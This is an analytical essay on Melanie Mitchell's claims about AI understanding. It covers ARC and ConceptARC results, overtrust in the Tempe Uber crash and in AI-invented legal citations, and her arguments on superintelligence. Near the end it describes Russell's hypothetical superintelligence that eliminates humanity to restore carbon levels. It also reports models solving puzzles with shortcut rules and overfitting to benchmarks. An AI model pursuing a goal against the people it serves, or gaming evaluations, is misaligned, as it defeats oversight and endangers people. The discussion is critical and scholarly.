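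*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which Mitchell wrote with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard, introduced an easier set of puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each. The idea is that someone who has a concept should recognize it in all its forms. GPT-4 failed this test, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that both the text and image versions of the model did much worse than people.

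Two years later the gap in scores had closed, at least when the models received the grids as numbers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, therefore looked at how the models reached their answers. They asked each model for its rule as well as its grid, then judged whether the rule was the one the designers had intended, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong. They judged the rules that people had written in the 2023 study in the same way.

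| Solver | Correct, grids given as numbers | Correct, grids given as pictures | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% |

The models could write and run Python programs in the picture test, and also in the runs with number grids behind the last column.

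In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from each grid. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. On another puzzle, where the solver must pick the colour in the middle, Claude chose the second smallest of the least frequent numbers and got the right answer by luck.

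This strongly supports Mitchell's warning that correct answers can mislead, though the comparison with people is uneven. The human participants saw pictures, so they could not have used the numbers that encode the colours, and nobody has tested people on number grids. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Leaving those out raises the human figure from 7% to about 9%, still far below o3's.

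A model may not have used the rule it writes down, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the stated rule. On pictures, the scores understated the models' ability to abstract. For example, o3 often found the right rule but failed to apply it, stating the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but producing only 29.2% of them correctly.

### What a high ARC-AGI score shows

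Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, became the best-known measure of abstract reasoning in AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the kind of name Mitchell had warned about in 2021. The best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. At the end of that year, an early version of o3 scored 76% on another hidden set, and 88% when allowed more reasoning before answering. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". Mitchell titled a post in her newsletter, *AI*, "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?"

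The designers then made the puzzles harder. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the research, the average person solves 76% of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of ARC-AGI-2. AI systems' scores at first fell much more steeply between the two versions. But the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, though the second figure comes from OpenAI's own table.

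ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with interactive ones, which people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, said the best AI score at the time was 0.50%. On 3 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's own features to manage the model's working memory. The Foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

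A model can't have reached scores like these by looking up the answers, because the official puzzles are hidden and no two are quite alike. It has to find a rule from a few examples, an ability that Mitchell's account of understanding requires and that GPT-4 mostly lacked. A system that scores 95% can do something that the systems of 2018 could not.

The scores don't show how far the ability extends beyond ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that models have probably overfitted to the first two sets, meaning that they have learned peculiarities of ARC as well as general reasoning. Its evidence is that a model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) makes the same argument, but also credits the best models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to adapt to new problems.

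Beger and colleagues tried to measure how much a model's score depends on familiar digits by replacing the ten that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". The change shouldn't affect a solver that has found the rule. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. This was a preliminary test of one model, and symbols may be harder for it to process for reasons unrelated to abstraction. If the result holds up, familiarity with the digits accounted for about a sixth of the score on the first set and a quarter or more on the second, so most of the model's ability didn't depend on it.

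### Newer tests from 2026

Mitchell's latest test asks for more than one use of a rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reason that someone who has grasped a rule can do other things with it besides solving the next grid. They gave models 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and set five tasks for each:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- tell valid examples from faulty ones
- invent a new example
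- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The five models, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. They passed all five tasks on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that had never been public.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passes each task 85% of the time, with its failures scattered at random, will pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this, and found that the models did somewhat better than such a calculation predicts. They have no human scores to compare with the 1% to 8%, because they checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the usual way. People would surely fail some of the five tasks too.

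In a more telling follow-up, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything, leaving out the very simple ones, and tested it ten more times on each with fresh examples. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Models also sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave an answer that contradicted it. The researchers compare this to a Potemkin village, a facade of understanding with little behind it. But each task began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time, and some of the contradictions may come from finding the rule once and missing it the next time. That is still a weakness, because a person who has found the rule usually remembers it.

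Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, reached a similar result with 1,600 new puzzles built on Mitchell's 16 concepts. They tested only models whose weights are public, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right but solved all ten grids on only 23.2% of the puzzles. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles, so it had evidently mastered some rules. But on about 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and others wrong, although the same rule applied to all ten.

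However, the study also found signs that the model forms something like a general idea of "moving" or "recolouring" objects. Mondorf and colleagues examined the numbers inside the model as it read each puzzle, and measured whether puzzles with the same kind of change produced similar patterns. The patterns were similar in 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, and matching the puzzles for visual appearance barely lowered the figure. It is still unknown whether the model uses these general ideas to solve the puzzles.

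Within each family of models, the larger ones did better. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored nearly twice as high as Qwen3.5-9B, which has a third as many weights. But other changes between generations helped much more than size. Qwen3-32B, which is slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B but from the previous generation, scored only 10.5%.

The researchers also trained a tiny network from scratch on the examples that came with each puzzle. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24, and the second score was higher than any of the large models'. More data of exactly the right kind made up for the network's small size. But needing eight times as many examples is hardly what Mitchell means by abstraction, since the point of these puzzles is to find the rule from three.

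### "Jagged Intelligence" and the strongest reply

In her essay for The Yale Review, published on 8 June 2026, Mitchell groups such results under the term "jagged intelligence". Someone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly do simple sums, so one human skill is a guide to others. An AI system's abilities can't be inferred from one another in this way. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

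One of her examples is a school arithmetic problem to which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details. Distracting sentences caused similar trouble for the reading programs of 2017.

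Much of the essay is about why test scores mislead. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A model may also be right for the wrong reason. One network was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. And people who design tests for humans assume that no test-taker has memorized much of the internet.

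Mitchell is equally doubtful of forecasts about jobs. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell writes, AI has replaced no radiologists, and there is a shortage of them. She argues that this is because tests measure separate tasks, while most jobs require people to see how the tasks fit together and to adapt when something changes.

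The essay is weakest in explaining why the models are inconsistent. Mitchell suggests that the cause lies in the limits of learning from language, without a body, curiosity or any stake in the outcome. But uneven training would also produce uneven skills. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but they have no such method for much of everyday life. Several of her examples also involve old systems, including GPT-4, from 2023, and the one in a 2018 skin-lesion study. Her own 2026 experiments are better evidence that the problem persists.

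Her critics can answer that systems she says lack humanlike understanding now do work that seems to require it. The Yale Review essay mentions FrontierMath, a set of math problems that go up to research level. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

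AI performance on software tasks has risen similarly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026.

These results are harder to attribute to memorization or shortcuts than a test score is. If a theorem is new, its proof wasn't in the training data, and a proof that relied on a shortcut would fail a checker that rejects any invalid step. At a scientific conference that Science News covered, Mitchell said that "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation" is the core of understanding. Proving a new theorem is doing the right thing in a new situation, so by her standard these systems have at least part of what understanding requires.

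The standard also includes reliability, and on that point Mitchell has a good answer. METR's measure counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is weak evidence of understanding. In mathematics a checker can discard the failures, so readers of the published proofs can't tell how many attempts went wrong, but much other work has no such checker.

Mitchell could also point out that in 2021 she already counted complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines. That is true, but she can use this reply only a few times. If she reclassifies every ability that machines acquire as easy, no achievement can count as evidence against her.

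### How the claim and the forecast have fared

So far the evidence mostly supports Mitchell's claim that scale alone would not be enough, if "alone" is taken literally. GPT-4 was far larger than any model that existed in 2018, and it still fell well short of people on ConceptARC. The big gains on abstract puzzles came when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. In the Yale Review essay, Mitchell calls chatbots "highly complex software systems" because of the further training they receive. Nobody has shown that a larger network with more text, and nothing else, would have reached the same results.

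Mitchell's advice to turn away from ever bigger networks and back to the study of intelligence itself has fared much worse. Developers instead built much bigger networks and added new training methods, few of which came from research on human cognition, and got much further than a reader of the op-ed would have expected. Anyone who took "not likely to unlock" to mean that this line of research was nearly exhausted was wrong.

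It is still an open question whether larger networks and more data will remove the remaining unevenness. In the 2026 experiments, the models often applied a rule correctly to one example and wrongly to the next. The experiments don't show that this will last, and stronger models were available by the time the results came out.

Whether the forecast was right depends on what "human level" means. Zuckerberg's version is easier to judge because he named particular abilities and a deadline that has passed. He has a reasonable case on language, but not on vision if that includes making sense of what one sees. o3, a leading model of that year, solved 29% of the ConceptARC grids from pictures, while people solved 73%. Mitchell was right that he would miss at least part of his target.

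Legg predicted only that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. It has done so if human level means beating most people on difficult written tests, but few people in the field would yet say that AI matches a competent adult across the whole range of things adults do, with the same reliability. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still did not expect the first general AI system until October 2032.

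On the stricter reading, Mitchell's forecast has held, but she was too certain of it. In 2018 she grouped Legg's prediction with earlier forecasts of human-level AI that had failed. When Herbert Simon's deadline for machines to do any human work passed in 1985, nobody could seriously have argued that he had been right. In late 2026 people do argue about whether Legg was right, and the answer depends on how human-level AI is defined.

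## Overtrust: relying on AI systems beyond their reliability

An AI system that handles most tasks well but fails on a few that look no harder mainly endangers people who have stopped checking it, and Mitchell's fifth premise is that many people will stop. In her New York Times op-ed, she asks readers to imagine an airport security system that keeps them off a flight because it confuses their face with a criminal's, and a self-driving car that fails, in unusual light, to notice that they are about to cross the street. An accident similar to the second example had happened less than eight months before the op-ed, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona.

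### Trust, reliance and the cost of checking

Psychologists and engineers were studying how far people should trust machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in aircraft, ships and factories. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of this research, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what people actually do, and it doesn't always match their trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a lawyer with a deadline may use a program that she doesn't much trust.

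Lee and See define overtrust as trusting a machine beyond its capabilities, and distrust as trusting it less than its capabilities warrant. In their example of overtrust, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation.

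In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called these two kinds of failure misuse and disuse. They also described a third, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine. Mitchell's warning covers both misuse and abuse, because she fears that people will give AI systems too much trust and too much autonomy, and the person who decides how much autonomy a system gets is often a manager who never uses it.

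Automation bias is narrower than overtrust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when there is evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. A bank that lets a program refuse loans without human review may be overtrusting the program, but this is not automation bias, because no person is weighing the output against anything else.

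Relying on an imperfect tool isn't always overtrust. Suppose a program errs in 1% of cases, and a person can check a case for $2 and catch any error. Checking 100 cases costs $200 and catches one error on average, so it pays only if an error costs more than $200. Even with the same error rate, it would make sense to leave the program's notes of a weekly meeting unchecked, but not its notes of which drugs a patient is allergic to.

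### Why Mitchell expects too much trust

Mitchell thinks people overestimate AI systems because they judge them as they would a person. In a Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, she gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. We would expect a person with incredible intuition about Go to have it about other things too, but AlphaZero could not transfer its skill to anything else.

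Fluent language can also lead people to trust an AI system too much. Someone who can write clearly about how two drugs interact has usually studied the subject, but a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. The quality of its prose is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy.

Some older evidence suggests that people respond to machines socially. According to Lee and See, dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Neither phrase indicates how accurate the software is. But people can prefer a program's manner without accepting its wrong answers, so this is only modest support for Mitchell's argument.

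Her second reason is that the errors are hard to predict. If people knew which inputs a system would get wrong, they could check those and rely on it for the rest. In the passage from her book quoted on Goodreads, she concludes that where reliable performance is critical, humans "are still needed in the loop", meaning a person should check the output or be ready to take over. Her examples include translation and driving in a crowded city.

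In the op-ed, Mitchell partly attributes the field's neglect of deeper questions about intelligence to commercial pressure on researchers to produce systems that work "well enough" on narrow tasks. Commercial pressure also affects trust. A company that buys such a system often saves money only if it stops paying someone to check the results, so it has a motive to believe the checks are unnecessary.

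### How an average error rate can mislead

A system that works "well enough" usually works well enough on average, and the average depends on which cases come up. Suppose an insurer tries out a program that decides claims, and it errs on 1% of ordinary claims and 40% of unusual ones. Its overall error rate then depends heavily on how many claims are unusual.

| Unusual claims | Errors on ordinary claims | Errors on unusual claims | All errors | Average error rate |
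|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% of 9,800 = 98 | 40% of 200 = 80 | 178 | 1.78% |
| 20% | 1% of 8,000 = 80 | 40% of 2,000 = 800 | 880 | 8.8% |

During the trial, 2% of claims are unusual, and clerks check every decision. Working alone, the clerks would get 3% of either kind of claim wrong, or 300 in 10,000. The manager sees that the program makes only 178 errors, concludes that it is better than the clerks, and removes the check. Then a flood makes 20% of the claims unusual. The program now makes 880 errors, nearly three times as many as the clerks would have made, although its error rate on each kind of claim hasn't changed. It does worse than the clerks once unusual claims exceed about 5% of the total.

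The manager could have done better even without a flood. In the trial, the program got 80 of the 200 unusual claims wrong, and the clerks would have got about six wrong. If the program had decided the ordinary claims and the clerks the unusual ones, together they would have made about 98 + 6 = 104 errors, fewer than either would make alone. But this works only if someone can tell in advance which claims are unusual. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust in particular functions of a machine rather than in the whole machine. Mitchell's point about unforeseeable errors is that such trust is hard to achieve with AI, because a case that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual for the program.

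Spot checks can also mislead the manager. If she picks 50 claims at random from the trial, there is about a 41% chance (0.9822^50) that the program got all of them right, even though it gets two in five unusual claims wrong.

Reporting the error rate separately for each kind of claim would help, as would testing the program on many unusual claims. But testers can only do this for kinds of cases they have thought of, and nobody sorting animal photographs would have thought to test for blurred backgrounds. Using the program may also increase the share of unusual claims, if fraudsters discover which claims it wrongly accepts.

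### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that the car's radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

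The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, changing the label several times. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

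The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to respond instead, but the software gave her no warning during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 miles an hour.

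The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. Supervising such a machine is in some ways harder than driving, because nothing happens for hours and then the supervisor has a few seconds to react.

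Uber had also weakened its own safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. It argued that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person to do both. Uber could check its operators on video but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at videos of the operator involved in the crash before it happened.

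The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the woman's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

Mitchell cited the crash in the Quanta Magazine interview. She said engineers have to decide how certain a car should be of an obstacle before it stops, and that Uber had set this threshold "quite high". She was right that there is a trade-off. Uber delayed the braking because of false alarms, and, as she also said, cars that stop unexpectedly cause problems too. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle ran into the test car. But the high threshold only partly explains the crash. The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, and the software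 misjudged what she was and where she was going.

The crash fits Mitchell's fifth premise fairly well, although Uber did not think its software was reliable. It put a person in each car because it expected failures, but it trusted the combination of car and operator too much. In an emergency the car depended on the operator, who had come to rely on it. This could happen without Uber or the operator crediting the car with human qualities. Dozens of uneventful trips and a phone within reach may have been enough.

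### Court filings with invented cases

Mitchell's point about human qualities applies better to lawyers who use chatbots. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions dealing with such fabrications. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By early May 2026 it held 1,398, and by mid-November more than 2,000. Most involve people who represented themselves, but over 800 involve licensed lawyers.

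Invented cases are only part of the problem. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

The number of decisions understates how many false citations people file, since Charlotin includes only those that a court has dealt with. It is also a poor measure of how likely a given lawyer is to overtrust a chatbot, because nobody knows how many lawyers found the invented cases and removed them before filing. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges have probably also become quicker to look for fake citations.

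Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and a later brief contained one more. The judge found bad faith, entered a default judgment against his client, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

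More checks by AI were a poor substitute for looking up the cases, because a second program may share the first one's weaknesses, much as a picture designed to fool one network often fools another. The risk of a fake citation also grows with the number of citations in a brief. If each citation had only a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a brief with 60 of them would have a 45% chance of containing at least one fake.

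Experience and official position don't prevent the mistake. Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this* reports that in a patent case handled by a lawyer with 27 years of experience, none of the eight precedents cited in a filing existed. Charlotin's database also includes a Quebec arbitrator whose award a court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on nonexistent authorities. Specialized software doesn't guarantee accuracy either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering.

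One Korean judge said, "In the past, we could trust what was written in a brief." A lawyer who gave a case name, a court and a number had almost always seen the case, or at least a reference to it in another document. A language model can produce all three for a case that doesn't exist. These details are now weak evidence of research, and readers who still rely on them will trust briefs too much.

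Mitchell also predicted that people would overtrust AI "while not being fully aware" of its limits. This describes the lawyers of 2023 better than those of 2026. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The New York lawyer cited another nonexistent case after the judge had warned him. Some lawyers must still believe that their own program is an exception. Others may know the risk and take it because checking is tedious. In that case the problem is reliance more than trust, and another warning won't help much.

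The remaining errors may also become harder to find. According to Hicks, in tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they didn't need to, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but the cases in such a brief are real, so only a lawyer who knows the dispute and reads the cases is likely to notice the errors.

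### When people trust machines too little

Mitchell predicts that people will trust AI too much, but people also often distrust machines that would serve them well. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to the accuracy of their choice. People who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake, a tendency the researchers called algorithm aversion.

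*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) also reports that human operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much.

Parasuraman and Riley give false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate program can produce many of them when the disease it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 patients in 10,000 have the disease. A program detects all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. Doctors then receive about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. The program is correct for about 99% of patients, but a doctor who sees only the alarms finds it wrong about ten times out of eleven. If she starts to ignore it, she may miss patients it would have helped her find.

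This suggests how both tendencies can exist together, since people may trust a machine too little when its errors are conspicuous and too much when they are hidden. People can't help noticing a false alarm, but an invented citation looks real until somebody searches for it. If this explanation is right, people are more likely to overtrust language models than older automation, because language models produce a plausible answer even when they are wrong.

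Refusing to use a reliable machine can lead to deaths. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, that most of these deaths could be linked to human error, and that automation could reduce them significantly. A technology that prevented even a tenth of all road deaths would save more than 3,600 people a year. The link to human error doesn't show that a machine would have done better in each crash, since machines also make errors. But Kraus (2019) notes in *The more you know* that drivers who distrust a system will keep control even where it would drive more safely than they do.

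The Tempe crash also involved harm of this kind. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its self-driving software was running. In Volvo's own simulations of the crash, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The reason was therefore technical and had little to do with distrust, and engineers solved both problems after the crash. Still, Uber relied too much on its own software while doing without braking that would probably have saved the woman's life.

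Institutions don't always overtrust AI either. Mitchell reports that hospitals kept training radiologists despite Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop. Her fifth premise is therefore too sweeping if it means that people will generally trust AI too much. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people are bad at matching their trust to a machine's reliability and that some will trust it too much when the stakes are high. That still justifies a serious warning, but it changes the remedy, because telling everyone to be more suspicious of AI would reduce overtrust and increase undertrust.

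### Whether overtrust depends on a lack of understanding

Mitchell bases her warning on the claim that AI systems lack humanlike understanding, but overtrust doesn't require this. The crew of the Royal Majesty relied on the ship's navigation system because it normally worked, not because they thought it understood the sea, and they didn't notice when it stopped working. People can overtrust any machine that usually works if its failures are hard to foresee or detect.

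A machine that understood things as people do could also invite overtrust. Patients sometimes trust an experienced surgeon too much, partly because he understands anatomy. Nobody overtrusts a kitchen timer, which understands nothing, because everyone knows what it can do and can hear whether it has rung. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical. They mean the user's understanding of the machine, and a lack of it makes overtrust possible.

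Mitchell's first premise is still useful because it helps explain why people who judge AI systems by their fluency and skill tend to trust them too much. It also suggests leaving to humans the cases that depend on common sense about what people want and are likely to do. Uber's software in Tempe made no provision for jaywalkers, though every human driver knows that people jaywalk. But Uber could have found this gap without a theory of understanding. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves.

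Greater reliability would not necessarily end overtrust. Suppose the insurer's program improves until it makes a tenth as many errors on each kind of claim, or about 18 in 10,000 claims under the conditions of the trial. A manager who spot-checks 50 claims would then have a 91% chance of finding no errors, and clerks who almost never find one would probably pay less attention. Customers would still be better off. Even if the clerks stopped checking, about 18 errors would get through, compared with 89 before the improvement if the clerks had caught half of the original 178.

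That gain lasts only as long as the insurer uses the program for the same work. If the manager lets the program decide larger claims or cancel policies without human approval because of its good record, each remaining error may cost far more. Mitchell's worry about giving machines too much autonomy therefore applies to good systems as well as bad ones, since a good record is usually why people give a machine more to do.

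## What Mitchell says about superintelligence

In her 2018 op-ed for The New York Times, Mitchell gives superintelligence half a sentence before she turns to overtrust. She doesn't say who worries about it or why she disagrees. In later texts she gives several reasons for not sharing the worry, but she is less sure of them than the op-ed suggests.

### A ranking for the near term

The ranking in her book covers only the near term, so it leaves open how dangerous superintelligence would be later. But in a passage quoted on Goodreads, the book also includes a comparison with no time limit, by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who writes that he is "far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence". He argues that a machine can make many good decisions and then one day fail spectacularly on an event that was missing from its training data. This is a good reason to fear stupid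 machines, but it doesn't show that intelligent ones would be less dangerous.

The urgency of the question depends on how long the near term lasts. In the prologue of her book, Mitchell recalls thinking in 2014 that AI would not reach broad, humanlike intelligence within a century. In her second New York Times op-ed, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, published in autumn 2019, she wrote that it would take "many decades, if not centuries". Someone who accepts that estimate can put off asking whether general intelligence would be dangerous, but someone who expects it by 2035 needs to know.

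### What terrified Hofstadter

The title of Mitchell's prologue, "Terrified", refers to Hofstadter's terror, which was mostly not about superintelligence.

The composer David Cope created a program called EMI that wrote pieces in the style of famous composers, and Hofstadter found one of its Chopin imitations so good that it deeply troubled him. He later gave a lecture at the Eastman School of Music, where a pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI. Many of the school's theory and composition teachers thought EMI's was the real Chopin. Hofstadter told Mitchell that if a small chip could trivialize a mind like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

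This fear would come true if a program composed as well as Chopin by means of a "bag of tricks", even if it never did anything else and harmed nobody. Bostrom's fear is almost the reverse, because a superintelligence could destroy humanity whether its methods were profound or shallow.

Mitchell answers Hofstadter with what she calls the book's take-home message, that people overestimate advances in AI and underestimate the complexity of their own intelligence. If human thought is that complex, it won't be easy to mechanize. This is a weaker answer to Bostrom, because a machine that is hard to build may still be dangerous once it is built.

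Her summary also makes Hofstadter's fear sound narrower than it was. She writes that it was not about AI becoming too smart, but she quotes him on the Singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes as the point when AI exceeds human intelligence. Hofstadter strongly doubted Kurzweil's forecast, but he thought people would be "relics" if it came true, and he didn't want his children to be "left in the dust".

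Mitchell has said she worried less about superintelligence because she saw no exponential growth in people's knowledge of how intelligence works. Kurzweil had based his argument on the exponential growth of computing power. Her reply assumed that engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build much of it, and language models have since cast doubt on that assumption.

Language models also surprised Hofstadter. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes him as saying he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose neurons fire in only one direction. He said this "just shows that I'm naive". In a language model, signals pass through the layers from input to output without looping back, although each word the model produces becomes part of its next input.

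### The argument against Russell and Bostrom

Mitchell discusses superintelligence most fully in the 2019 op-ed, partly adapted from her book. In it she replies to Bostrom and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had just published *Human Compatible*.

Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. He asks what would happen if it decided to do this by reducing the human population to zero. He warns that if people "insert the wrong objective" into a machine more intelligent than they are, they lose. Mitchell says he and Bostrom also think that a machine with general intelligence would quickly become superintelligent, since it could read everything ever written and make discoveries that increased its own mental powers. They argue that even a small chance of this is reason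 to prepare now.

This machine would be wiser and more socially skilled than any human and would keep the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, yet it would lack the common sense to see that nobody wants the climate fixed that way. Mitchell finds this combination strange and doubts, for four reasons, that these qualities can go together.

1. Human intelligence is an integrated whole. Emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest.
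2. The goals of a generally intelligent machine would grow along with its other qualities, because it would be part of human society and culture. Nobody could easily insert them.
3. General intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and these would temper the way the machine pursued its goals.
4. Many human limits, such as irrational biases, may be inseparable from general intelligence, so a superintelligence without them "may be a myth".

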